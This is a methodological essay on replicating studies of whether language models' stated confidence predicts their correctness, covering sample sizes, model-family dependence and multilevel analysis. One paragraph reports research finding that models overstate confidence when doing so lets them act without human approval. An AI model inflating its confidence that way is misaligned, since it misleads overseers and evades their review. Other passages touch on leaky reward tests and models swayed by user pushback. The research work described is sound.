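The prediction that confidence is only weakly linked to correctness is hard to disprove, because almost any result fits some reading of "weakly". A more testable version might predict that when chat models released in 2026 answer text questions with checkable answers, their stated confidence from 0 to 100 has an average AUROC below 0.65. The AUROC would be calculated separately for each model and task, then averaged. This version specifies the signal, statistic, population and threshold.

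The smallest difference in AUROC that counts as meaningful should depend on how people will use the confidence scores. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a company checks the fifth of its answers with the lowest confidence. Checking a random fifth would catch 20% of the errors. If confidence has bell-shaped distributions of equal spread for right and wrong answers, the company would catch about 24% of errors at an AUROC of 0.55, 34% at 0.65 and 45% at 0.75. Each increase of 0.05 in AUROC would catch about five more of every hundred errors, so 0.05 is a sensible threshold.

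Setting that difference in advance also lets researchers conclude that an effect is small, which they can't do from a non-significant result alone. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether training a coding model with tests that accept some wrong programs harms the model. Zhang decided beforehand that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points wouldn't matter. The observed loss was 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75, so any average harm in that experiment was probably below 1.5 points.

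### The same questions or new ones

A direct replication gives the original questions and prompts to new models. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with new questions, tasks or modalities. Lee's study of three handwritten exam answers shows why researchers need both. Even if fifty more models matched those three texts to their writers, the result would cover only those three texts. But if researchers changed the texts and models together and got a different result, they couldn't tell which change caused it.

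One solution is to include the original questions as one task and make the other tasks differ from it in steps. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this when testing how much independent information a panel of nine models provides. The models first judged whether one sentence follows from another, then did the same with sentences from a different collection, and finally did a different task, choosing the better explanation of a story. The panel was worth 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 independent votes on the three tests, respectively, so the finding didn't depend on the first collection or task.

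### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every model answers every question under every prompt. A difference between two models then can't come from one of them having had easier questions. A reasonable minimum for the text part would be:

| Factor | Minimum | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six families, two models each | Differences between families from differences between models |
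| Tasks | Three types, two question sets each | The type of task from the particular question set |
| Prompts | Two | The model's behaviour from the wording of the request |
| Signals | Two, for the same answers | What the model reports from what other signals contain |

Two question sets per type matter because a model's confidence may not track its correctness equally well on different sets that share a label such as "reasoning". *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions and sorted the subjects into six types. A model's AUROC in one subject predicted its AUROC in other subjects of the same type no better than its AUROC in subjects of different types (the correlation across models was 0.17 in both cases).

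Details of the procedure can create patterns that look like findings. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Within one model, such groups appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a new seed for every call and rotating the answer options.

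### Why ten models may not be ten tests

Models from one company often share training data, methods and sometimes a parent model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and, on a second leaderboard, also for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies.

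Two Llama models, one of which accepts images, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A researcher who counted them as one text model and one vision model would be testing almost the same model twice. Models from different companies can also be near-duplicates. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Researchers can catch such cases in a pilot by calculating this agreement for every pair of models, and then count near-duplicates as one model.

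Distilled models are harder to classify. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, is a Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, so it isn't independent of either family.

Choosing models from different families only partly reduces shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained probes on 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. The average correlation between two probes' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them.

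A replication also needs to know how similar the models' AUROCs are. In Cacioli's data, family averages ranged from 0.573 for Google's Gemma to 0.777 for Anthropic. The published averages and ranges imply, very roughly, a standard deviation of 0.06 between families and 0.07 between models within a family. About 45% of the variance in AUROC is then between families. If ρ is that share, k the number of models and m the number from each family, then:

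equivalent number of independent models = k ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For twelve models, this gives:

| Families | Models per family | Equivalent independent models | Standard error of the average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.0 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.1 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 2 | 8.3 | 0.033 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.027 |

By the same formula, ten models from one family are also worth only about two independent models. Even that overstates their value, because you can't measure how much families differ by testing only one. Testing one model from each of twelve families gives the most precise average, but you can't then separate differences between families from differences between models. Two models per family is a reasonable compromise. These figures are only a planning guide, because they come from seven families on one benchmark, and two of those families are Google's.

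Models that answer the same questions also tend to get the same ones wrong. Kohli's nine models came from seven families, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Treating all nine as one group in the formula above gives the 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree and took the majority's answer as correct, so the correlation may be different for factual questions.

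A few bad questions could skew a confidence study's results for every model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all failed six of 46 graduate-level science questions. When models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, their confidence tended to be high. The models may share misconceptions, or the answer key may be wrong. If the key were wrong, every model would look overconfident, and adding a fifth model would repeat the error.

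Different models may partly share the same pattern of confidence across questions. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer each question. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. If that also holds for graded confidence, a second set of questions may add more to a replication than several extra models.

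### Matched questions across modalities

A study that compares text questions from one benchmark with image questions from another changes the content as well as the modality. To keep the content the same, researchers can take a written question, such as "Which planet has the shortest year?", and present it as text, as an image of that text and as a recording of someone reading it aloud. They also need questions that a model can't answer without a picture or sound, because reading printed words is a small part of what people use vision models for.

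| Version | What the model must do | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | Answer the question | Baseline for the next two rows |
| Image of the text | Read the words, then answer | Visual input without a scene to interpret |
| Recording of the text | Recognise the words, then answer | Audio input without other sounds to interpret |
| Question that needs a picture or sound | Interpret the picture or sound, then answer | Perception, when compared with the next row |
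| Same question with a written description | Answer from the description | Reasoning without perception |
| Same question with neither | Guess from the wording and options | How much the text gives away |

If AUROC falls when the text is shown as an image, the model has trouble with visual input itself. If it falls only when the model must interpret a picture, perception is the more likely cause. The description must contain everything needed to answer the question and no extra hints, so people should check that they can answer from it alone.

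Every version of a question should have the same wording, options and confidence request. Researchers should leave out questions with equations, tables or very long options because these are hard to follow by ear. This makes the comparison fairer but limits it to questions that work as speech. In a separate call, researchers can ask the model to transcribe the image or recording, which shows how often it misread or misheard the question.

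### Keeping difficulty from passing for modality

Models will probably make more errors on some versions than on others, and this alone can change AUROC. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), a study of confidence in reasoning models, discards answers at random until it has equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Doing so here wouldn't match the versions for difficulty, because the right answers that remain could still include lucky guesses.

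Balancing right and wrong answers by dropping right ones can also distort measured calibration. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 80 of them right, keeping all 20 errors and a representative 20 of the right answers leaves AUROC at 0.625 but raises ECE from 0.04 to about 0.33. The increase comes from removing three quarters of the right answers, not from any change in the model.

A better comparison keeps only the questions on which the model chose the same option in both versions, as Fu and colleagues did for answers with and without reasoning. But it leaves out every question where misreading the image changed the answer, and those errors may be the ones that the model's confidence doesn't reflect.

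Researchers therefore need to analyze the full set of questions separately. They can estimate how hard each version of a question is from how often the other model families answer it correctly, group the versions by difficulty, and weight the groups so that text and image have the same mix of difficulty. Matching only the average accuracy isn't enough, as the comparison of English with African languages showed. Where one modality has no questions as hard as the other's, researchers can't compare the two fairly and should leave that range of difficulty out.

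### How many questions

For a correlation r, the usual sample-size formula is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ C)² + 3, where C = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation of the given size. For a correlation of 0.1, C is 0.1003 and n is about 783 questions. *Localizing sensory processing sensitivity and its subdomains within its relevant trait space*, a study of a personality trait, also used the figure of 783. A correlation of 0.2 requires 194 questions, and one of 0.3 requires 85.

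With 783 questions, researchers can show that a correlation of 0.1 isn't zero, but they may care more about showing that the correlation is weak. If the true value is 0.1, ruling out a correlation of 0.2 or higher with a one-sided test takes about 590 questions. Showing that one model's correlation of 0.2 is higher than another's 0.1 takes about 1,500 questions per model if the models answer different questions.

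All these figures assume independent questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a benchmark with 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent made the standard error of accuracy too small by a factor of 1.88, so they gave only as much precision as about 700 independent questions. Likewise, 500 matched questions, each presented in text, image and speech, are a sample of 500 questions, not 1,500.

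AUROC needs enough errors as well as enough questions. If A is the expected AUROC, R the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones, a formula by Hanley and McNeil gives:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (R × W)

Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A)

Medical researchers use it to plan tests. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, expected an AUROC of 0.75 with 41 patients in one group and 152 in the other, which gives a standard error of 0.047. For a model's confidence with an AUROC of 0.65, the formula gives:

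| Accuracy | Errors in 1,000 questions | 95% interval | Questions needed for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.62 to 0.68 | 460 |
| 80% | 200 | 0.61 to 0.69 | 630 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.58 to 0.72 | 1,960 |
| 98% | 20 | 0.54 to 0.76 | 4,670 |

When a model is highly accurate, estimating its AUROC to within 0.05 takes roughly 100 errors. Cacioli had 250 questions for each combination of model and subject type, with a median of 20 errors. The median interval was 0.20 wide, almost exactly what the formula predicts for an AUROC of 0.70. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random, the models' overall AUROCs had a correlation of 0.87 between the halves, but each model's pattern of strengths across the six types had a correlation of only 0.16. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used about 1,270 questions per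 model and got intervals only 0.04 to 0.06 wide, partly because its AUROCs were high (0.78 to 0.90).

Detecting a difference between two AUROCs takes more data. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated the sample sizes needed to compare a medical test with an AUROC of 0.80 to a better one. Detecting a difference of 0.10 took 36 to 142 people with the condition and as many without it, and a difference of 0.02 took 909 to 3,709 in each group. For a model, the two groups are right and wrong answers, so detecting a difference of 0.02 would take at least 909 wrong answers. The smaller figures apply when the two scores are continuous and closely correlated across the same cases. A comparison of two confidence signals for the same answers can benefit from this correlation, but a comparison of two models benefits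 less because the models get different questions wrong.

Researchers must also check whether matched versions are equally hard. In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference in accuracy takes 969 questions. However, under the example's assumptions, the variance of the difference should be 1/12 rather than 1/9, which reduces the number to about 727. Miller also assumes that researchers can read each question's chance of a right answer from token probabilities. If they instead have one graded answer per version, they need about 3,600 questions, and a study with 500 could reliably detect only gaps of about eight points or more.

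All these formulas are approximations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. Simulation is safer for small or complicated designs. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can simulate studies in which two models' results are correlated because they tend to find the same questions difficult.

### The size of one affordable study

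Suppose a team tests 12 models from six families on six text tasks with 500 questions each. Each question takes two calls per model, one for the answer and one for the confidence. Eight of the models, from four families, also accept images and sound.

| Part | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 12 models × 3,000 questions × 2 prompts × 2 calls | 144,000 |
| Sampling agreement | 12 models × 1,200 questions × 5 extra answers | 72,000 |
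| Matched questions as images and speech | 8 models × 500 questions × 2 versions × 2 calls | 16,000 |
| Questions that need a picture or sound | 8 models × 1,000 questions × 3 versions × 2 calls | 48,000 |
| Repeats to detect changes in the models | 12 models × 300 questions × 2 repeats × 2 calls | 14,400 |
| Total | | 294,400 |

The text versions of the matched questions cost nothing extra, because they come from the 3,000. The total would be about $2,900, assuming an average of one cent per call, though long reasoning could multiply that. Open models need computing time instead. *Calibration Is Not Enough*, which tested 11 models, estimates that repeating its experiments would take about 600 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

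At 80% accuracy, each combination of model and task would have 100 errors, enough to estimate an AUROC of 0.65 to within about 0.06. At 95% accuracy the margin would be 0.10, so the team should choose tasks hard enough to produce more errors. It should not use the studied models' errors in a pilot to select individual questions, because a set of questions that had already produced confident errors would make confidence look like a worse guide to correctness than it is.

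The number of families limits the study more than the number of questions does. If the spread is roughly that in Cacioli's data, the observed average AUROC would have to be below about 0.58 to show that the true average for such models is below 0.65. With twelve families of two models each, an average below 0.61 would be enough, whereas doubling the number of questions would barely help.

### Fixing the plan in advance

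With 12 models and six tasks, researchers have 72 AUROCs to choose from. If none of the signals contained any information, three or four of the 72 would still differ significantly from 0.5 by chance. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, stops researchers from basing their claims on whichever results look best.

Zhang went further in a study of faulty tests by preregistering the replication. The first experiment used a small Qwen coding model. Before any data existed for two other model families, Zhang set three criteria for success and named one of the families, DeepSeek, as the decisive test. The results met all three criteria. Naming DeepSeek in advance prevented Zhang from later treating whichever family gave the more favourable result as the decisive one.

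The study also shows why a replication criterion must specify what has to repeat. Of the wrongly rewarded programs, 48% contained real bugs in the first family, 45% in the second and 63% in the third. Zhang concludes that the finding of a large share replicated, but no single number did. Zhang labels every claim as confirmatory or exploratory. One exploratory pattern, that models improved less on tasks with faulty tests, didn't clearly reappear in the other families.

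In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model overstates its confidence if high confidence lets it act without human approval. They found support for all five of their hypotheses and repeated the test on two more open-weight model families under a protocol they had fixed beforehand. The standardised effects were large, from 1.10 to 5.35, but the highest came from counting every reply separately instead of averaging the replies to each task. A replication plan should therefore also state the unit of analysis.

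A preregistered replication can be much narrower. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) examined stated confidence in a game with hidden information. In the first batch, none of the 22 captures that one AI player made with at least 50% confidence was correct. In a later batch, one of 40 was. The study reported the batches separately before pooling them, so any disagreement between them would have been visible. Their agreement makes luck an unlikely explanation, but because both batches used the same player and game, it doesn't show that other models behave this way.

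Plans often miss practical details. Michael and colleagues preregistered a comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities, but they couldn't get usable probabilities from DeepSeek or GPT-o3. In other models, reasoning before the answer distorted the probabilities. The plan also had no rule for 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "maybe", so the team dropped them, although they may have been the models' least confident answers. The paper lists its deviations from the plan so readers can judge them. A pilot with a few dozen questions per model would probably have exposed most of these problems.

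The team also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form. That rule discards more questions as a study adds models. If each of 12 models gives unusable answers to an independent random 5% of questions, only 54% of the questions remain. Keeping each model's usable answers and reporting how many are missing is usually better.

### Contamination, updates and missing probabilities

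A model may have been trained on a public benchmark, which can make its confidence look more informative than it is. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 new questions right and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.60. If the test also includes 50 questions whose answers the model has memorised, and it gets them all right with higher confidence than on any new question, the AUROC rises to 0.78, although the model is no better at judging its answers to new questions.

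Contamination can also affect some models more than others. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) drew its questions from three reports on climate science. GPT-3.5's training data ended before two of the reports came out, while other models could have seen all three. Researchers can reduce the problem by writing some questions after the newest model's training cut-off and keeping them private until testing ends. If the public and private questions are similarly difficult, the gap in AUROC between them roughly indicates how much contamination matters.

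Companies can change a commercial model without changing its name. Cacioli retested the model GLM-5 on 598 questions after three months. It was right both times or wrong both times on 98.5% of them, but its confidence scores from the two tests had a correlation of only 0.71. Without a same-day repeat, we can't tell whether the model had changed or its confidence always varies that much.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which looks for changes in models' behaviour, solves this by first comparing two samples from the same model to estimate how much variation to expect when nothing has changed. The method also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change. In the study costed above, the team could run one set of repeats on the first day and the other on the last.

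The team can keep models whose companies don't provide token probabilities, since dropping them would remove some of the strongest systems from the study. It can compare stated confidence with sampling agreement in all 12 models, and with token probabilities only where these are available. Any conclusion about token probabilities would then apply mainly to open models.

### Releasing every answer

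Aggregate scores can hide mistakes that are visible only in the individual answers. In the first version of Cacioli's study, GPT-oss-120B seemed almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.530. But the script had found no confidence value for 980 of the 1,500 answers and had filled in 50. After Cacioli removed those values, the AUROC was 0.800 on the 518 usable answers that remained. Cacioli also withdrew a conclusion about training methods that had depended on the false result.

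To make such errors easy to find, a team should release one row of data for each call. Each row should include the exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the raw reply, the answer and confidence that the script extracted, any token probabilities, and the grade. A missing confidence value should stay blank, with a note of the reason. The team can release the private questions once it no longer needs them for testing.

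## Analysing a replication and deciding how general a finding is

A replication with 12 models and six text tasks gives 72 estimates of the link between confidence and correctness. These estimates will differ partly by chance and partly because the link is stronger for some models or tasks. A multilevel model separates these two sources of variation.

### A multilevel model of correctness

Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues (2014), in *Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy*, set out such a model for experiments in which people study word pairs and predict which ones they will remember. With a few more terms, it works for AI models:

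log-odds of a right answer = level + slope × c

level = a + item + model + family + task + modality

slope = b + item′ + model′ + family′ + task′ + modality′

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The variable c is the number of standard deviations by which the model's confidence in an answer lies above or below its average confidence for that task, modality and prompt. Subtracting the average keeps differences between models in average confidence out of the slope, which would otherwise mix the within-model correlation with the pooled one.

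The average level is a, and the average slope is b. The other terms are departures from these averages. They let the level vary with how easy the question is and how strong the model is, and they let the slope, which links confidence to correctness, vary too. Suppose b is 0.5 and a model answers 80% of questions correctly at its average confidence. It is then right 87% of the time when its confidence is one standard deviation higher, and 71% when it is one standard deviation lower. If slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5 across families, a family one standard deviation below the average has a slope of zero, so its confidence is not linked to its correctness.

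| Variation in the slope between | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Items | Is confidence more informative on some questions than on others? |
| Models in one family | Can one model stand in for its siblings? |
| Families | Will the finding hold for another developer's models? |
| Tasks | Will it hold for another kind of question? |
| Modalities | Does it differ between text, images and sound? |

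With only three modalities, researchers should estimate a separate slope for each instead of a variance. They can also add a term for each combination of family and modality to test whether moving from text to images has the same effect in every family. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) similarly includes a term for each combination of model and language, which measures what remains after accounting for the model's overall strength and the problem's difficulty.

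Estimating the effects of such combinations takes enough data. *DEPART* (2026) covers seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, but it leaves out the three-way combination of model, benchmark and language. It has only one result for each, so it couldn't distinguish a real difference from noise. A confidence study has hundreds of answers per combination, so it can estimate more of these terms, though it still has few families.

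Including an item term in the level changes the meaning of b. Suppose models are more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, but can't tell right answers from wrong ones among questions of equal difficulty. Each model's AUROC over the full set would be above 0.5, but the item terms in the multilevel model would account for most of this link between confidence and correctness, leaving b close to zero. To measure both the shared and the model-specific parts of this link, researchers can split confidence into the average that all models gave to a question and each model's difference from that average. They should also report AUROC for each model, because someone using a single chatbot benefits from both parts.

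Item terms also make slopes look steeper. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of factual errors in five models, question difficulty had a standard deviation of 2.8 on the log-odds scale. If a model had a 50% chance of answering a typical question correctly, it would have a 94% chance on one that was a standard deviation easier. With that much variation, and assuming confidence is unrelated to difficulty, a slope of 0.5 for a given question shrinks to about 0.26 in an analysis without item terms. Odds ratios from analyses with and without item terms are therefore not comparable, and *Wrong with Confidence* reports both.

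### Why both models and questions are samples

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes a thought experiment that the psychologist Herbert Clark used in 1973. One experimenter believes that nouns score higher than verbs on some measure, and another believes the opposite. Each picks a fixed set of words, tests people on them and finds statistically significant support. Both results can be correct for the words tested, but neither shows what is true of nouns and verbs in general, and testing more people on the same words wouldn't change that.

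The same mistake is possible in confidence studies. Suppose confidence has no link with correctness over all possible questions. In any particular set of 50, the questions that models answer with high confidence may be slightly easier, which creates a small positive link. Every model with a similar pattern of confidence will show this link, so a test that treats the models as a sample, but not the questions, will find it significant once enough models are included.

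Murayama and colleagues simulated this problem with 20 to 80 people and 10 to 70 items. There was no true link between predictions and memory, but items differed in difficulty and people's predictions for the same item had a correlation of 0.3. The usual analysis calculates a statistic for each person and then tests the average. Its false positive rate should have been 5%, but it exceeded 30% in the worst cases. Adding people raised the rate, while adding items lowered it. The multilevel model kept it close to 5%.

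The team also took real memory results from 50 people on 40 word pairs and replaced the predictions with random ones. The usual analysis gave false positives 15% of the time, so the problem isn't limited to artificial data. It could be larger or smaller for AI models, depending on how closely their confidence agrees from question to question.

Using the same questions in two conditions gives some protection against false positives. When Murayama and colleagues compared two groups on the same items, the false positive rate stayed near 5% unless some items were relatively harder for one group. This exception matters when comparing modalities, because turning questions into images may make some much harder and leave others just as difficult as before.

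An analysis doesn't always have to treat models as a sample from a larger population. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats questions as a sample but estimates a separate effect for each model. That is the right choice for deciding which of six models is best, but it doesn't support conclusions about any other model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptive and not generalising beyond the models tested.

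The same applies when each row of data is a summary instead of a single answer. Kumaran compared AUROCs across combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and confidence format, and included a term for the model because combinations that share a model aren't independent. Leaving out such terms makes confidence intervals too narrow, as *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) points out in its analysis of how accuracy changes with model size.

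A multilevel model can also use data that other methods discard. In one memory experiment that Murayama and colleagues reanalysed, the usual statistic was undefined for 25 of 52 people, mostly because they had remembered everything they made predictions about, but the multilevel model included them all. Researchers can likewise include an AI model that makes no mistakes. Its answers contain little information about its own slope, so its estimated slope comes largely from the other models' data.

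### The average and the next family

Suppose a study finds that the correlation between confidence and correctness averages 0.12 across families, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and that it tested each family on enough questions that chance errors within families don't matter. The confidence interval gives a range for the average over all such families, while the prediction interval gives a range for one new family. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) drew this distinction for medical studies.

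average: mean ± t × SE

next family: mean ± t × √(SD² + SE²)

SD is the standard deviation between families, and SE is the standard error of the average, equal to SD divided by the square root of the number of families. The multiplier t accounts for the uncertainty from estimating SD with a limited number of families.

| Families tested | 95% interval for the average | 95% prediction interval | Chance that the next family's correlation is zero or negative |
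|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.01 to 0.25 | −0.24 to 0.48 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.06 to 0.18 | −0.14 to 0.38 | 17% |
| Unlimited | 0.12 | −0.12 to 0.36 | 16% |

Testing more families makes the estimate of the average correlation more precise, but the prediction interval for a new family can't become narrower than the real variation between families. With 20 families, researchers can conclude that the average correlation is positive and weak. The correlation in a new family could still be zero, slightly negative, or three times the average.

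The prediction intervals in the table use a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of families. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, uses k − 1 in its handbook. That gives an interval of −0.21 to 0.45 for six families and almost the same interval as in the table for 20.

The distinction often matters in medical research. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, examined 479 meta-analyses that had found a statistically significant average effect and some variation between trials. In 72% of them, the prediction interval included the possibility of no effect, and in 20% it included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction. Part of the reason is that many meta-analyses cover few trials, which widens the interval.

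Six families also give a poor estimate of how much the correlation varies between families. If the correlations are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.12 from six families is compatible with a true value from 0.07 to 0.29. With 20 families, the range is 0.09 to 0.18. Cochrane therefore warns that prediction intervals from few studies can be much too wide or too narrow, but encourages using them when there are about five or more studies.

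In a real study, chance errors within families also add to the observed variation. If each family answered only 100 questions, these errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, which would raise the standard deviation of the observed correlations from 0.12 to about 0.16. A prediction interval calculated directly from the observed correlations would therefore be too wide. A multilevel model avoids this by estimating the variation between families separately from the chance errors.

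To narrow the prediction interval further, researchers have to explain why families differ. If half the variance between families came from whether their models reason before answering, the remaining standard deviation would be 0.085. With unlimited families, the interval for a new family of known type would then extend 0.17 either side of its type's average, instead of 0.24. But Cochrane advises against this kind of analysis with fewer than ten studies, so a replication with six families could only suggest an explanation.

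A prediction interval applies only to families similar to those tested, as IntHout and colleagues stress. Researchers test the model families that are available, which are not a random sample of those developers might build. They could infer little about the first models trained to reason from an interval based on models that answer directly, however many families the study included.

### Leaving out one family at a time

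A leave-one-family-out check shows whether a conclusion depends on a single developer. Researchers remove all of a family's models, including close relatives sold under other names, and repeat the analysis. They then test whether the removed family's result falls within the prediction interval calculated from the remaining families.

Suppose six families have correlations of 0.02, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.36. Their average and standard deviation are both about 0.12, as in the earlier example. Without the last family, the average falls to 0.07 and the prediction interval for a new family is −0.05 to 0.19, far below the excluded family's 0.36. A weak correlation in five families and a stronger one in the sixth describes the data better than a single bell-shaped distribution does.

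Removing the family with the strongest link strengthens the evidence for a positive average. The other five families are so similar that the confidence interval narrows from [−0.01, 0.25] to [0.03, 0.11], which excludes zero. This doesn't justify dropping the sixth family, which may be the first sign of a training method that improves confidence. Researchers should report both results and look for an explanation.

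One surprising model family out of six isn't conclusive. Even if all six came from the same distribution, the chance that at least one would fall outside its 95% interval could be as high as about 30%. Testing a second model from the unusual family, or using a new set of questions, would help show whether the difference is real.

### Testing for "no useful link"

If an AUROC isn't significantly different from 0.5, confidence may be uninformative, or the study may have been too small to detect a useful signal. An equivalence test can distinguish these possibilities. Researchers decide in advance which values would be too close to 0.5 to matter, such as those from 0.45 to 0.55. They conclude that confidence has no useful link to correctness only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range, which is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The range needs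 a lower limit because confidence that is reliably higher for wrong answers is also a useful signal.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 80% and an observed AUROC of 0.52:

- With about 580 questions, the interval is 0.47 to 0.57. The result isn't significant, but it doesn't rule out a useful link.
- With about 2,300 questions, the interval is 0.495 to 0.545, which supports a claim of no useful link.

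To claim that confidence is uninformative in families like those studied, researchers need a prediction interval that lies within the equivalence range. An equivalence test on the average isn't enough, because correlations can vary between families. If they averaged exactly zero with a standard deviation of 0.12, a large study would confirm that the average was negligible, yet about 40% of families would have a correlation stronger than 0.1 in either direction.

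A Bayesian analysis can serve the same purpose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether written explanations of an AI system's output helped people make more accurate judgements. For every non-significant result on accuracy, it added a Bayesian estimate and compared it with a region of practical equivalence, a range of effects too small to matter.

### Why counting significant results misleads

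Researchers often summarise a replication by saying that an effect was significant in, for example, four of 12 models. That count depends heavily on sample size. Suppose the true correlation is 0.1 in every model. With 200 questions each, a model has a 29% chance of a significant result, so about three or four of the 12 will have one. With 783 questions each, about nine or ten will. Researchers using the smaller sample might conclude that the correlation exists only in some models, although it is the same in all of them.

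The same problem affects comparisons between modalities. If the correlation between a model's confidence and its correctness is 0.20 on 200 text questions and 0.12 on 200 different image questions, only the text result is significant, but the difference between the two correlations is not (p is about 0.4). Cochrane calls it extremely misleading to compare subgroups by their significance and recommends testing the difference directly.

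When the same model families answer both text and image questions, researchers should calculate the difference in calibration between text and images within each family. The average of these differences shows whether modality usually matters, and their prediction interval shows whether a new family is likely to change in the same direction. An average alone would hide the opposite changes that Ghinassi and colleagues found between images and sound in Gemini and MiniCPM.

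### Five criteria on 24 combinations

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested how a model's confidence changes during a conversation. After the model answered a short question, the user asked again, agreed, or offered either a wrong answer or the right one. Tran recorded four confidence signals, including stated confidence, token probabilities and a probe trained on the first answers. To see how general the patterns were, Tran applied five yes-or-no criteria to 24 combinations of model and dataset.

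| Criterion | Combinations that met it |
|---|---|
| The probe's score rose on wrong answers that the model kept after the user asked again or agreed | 24 of 24 |
| After the user asked again, token probabilities tended to rise while stated confidence did not | 24 of 24 |
| When the user offered the right answer, most apparent changes from right to wrong were grading errors | 24 of 24 |
| Offering the right answer corrected many errors, and the other messages corrected almost none | 19 of 24 |
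| Average stated confidence fell after all four messages | All six with Qwen2.5-7B, none in any other family |

The last result supports a claim about Qwen2.5-7B across several datasets, but not about language models in general or even other Qwen2.5 models. All six datasets were tested on that one model, so they don't count as six replications of a general finding. The pattern did not appear in the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, where average stated confidence rose slightly after the user agreed. In Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose after every message. Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave too few trustworthy confidence values for a proper test.

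The perfect scores also call for caution because the 24 combinations come from only eight models, five of them versions of Qwen. In addition, the criterion for token probabilities was easy to meet because it allowed stated confidence to stay the same. In an early test of Qwen2.5-7B, 172 of 200 questions showed the required pattern, but stated confidence fell on only 51 of them.

Tran originally scored the probe on the same questions used to train it, and the rise appeared in all 24 combinations. In a stricter test, Tran trained the probe on some questions and tested it on others. The rise remained clear in only two of the six models retested, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. It was close to zero in Qwen2-7B, became a fall in Mistral 7B and Phi-4, and depended on the user's message in Qwen2.5-14B. Tran calls a count of positive signs "the weakest form of this result" and also reports effect sizes.

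*Not One Belief* also shows why an observed value below a threshold doesn't establish equivalence. In two preregistered replications, Tran predicted that follow-up messages without an answer would correct fewer than 15% of the errors that had survived one repeated request. Every observed rate was below 15%, but some intervals extended as high as 26%. A later test with about 300 new errors per model ruled out 15% for three kinds of message. It couldn't do so for a fourth, where Llama's observed rate was 11.7%, with an interval from 8.6% to 15.9%.

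The more accurate confidence signal changed within one conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 and token probabilities had 0.85. After the user argued for a wrong answer, stated confidence had 0.73 and token probabilities had 0.63. A finding about first answers may therefore not hold one message later, even for the same model and questions.

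### Matching the claim to the results

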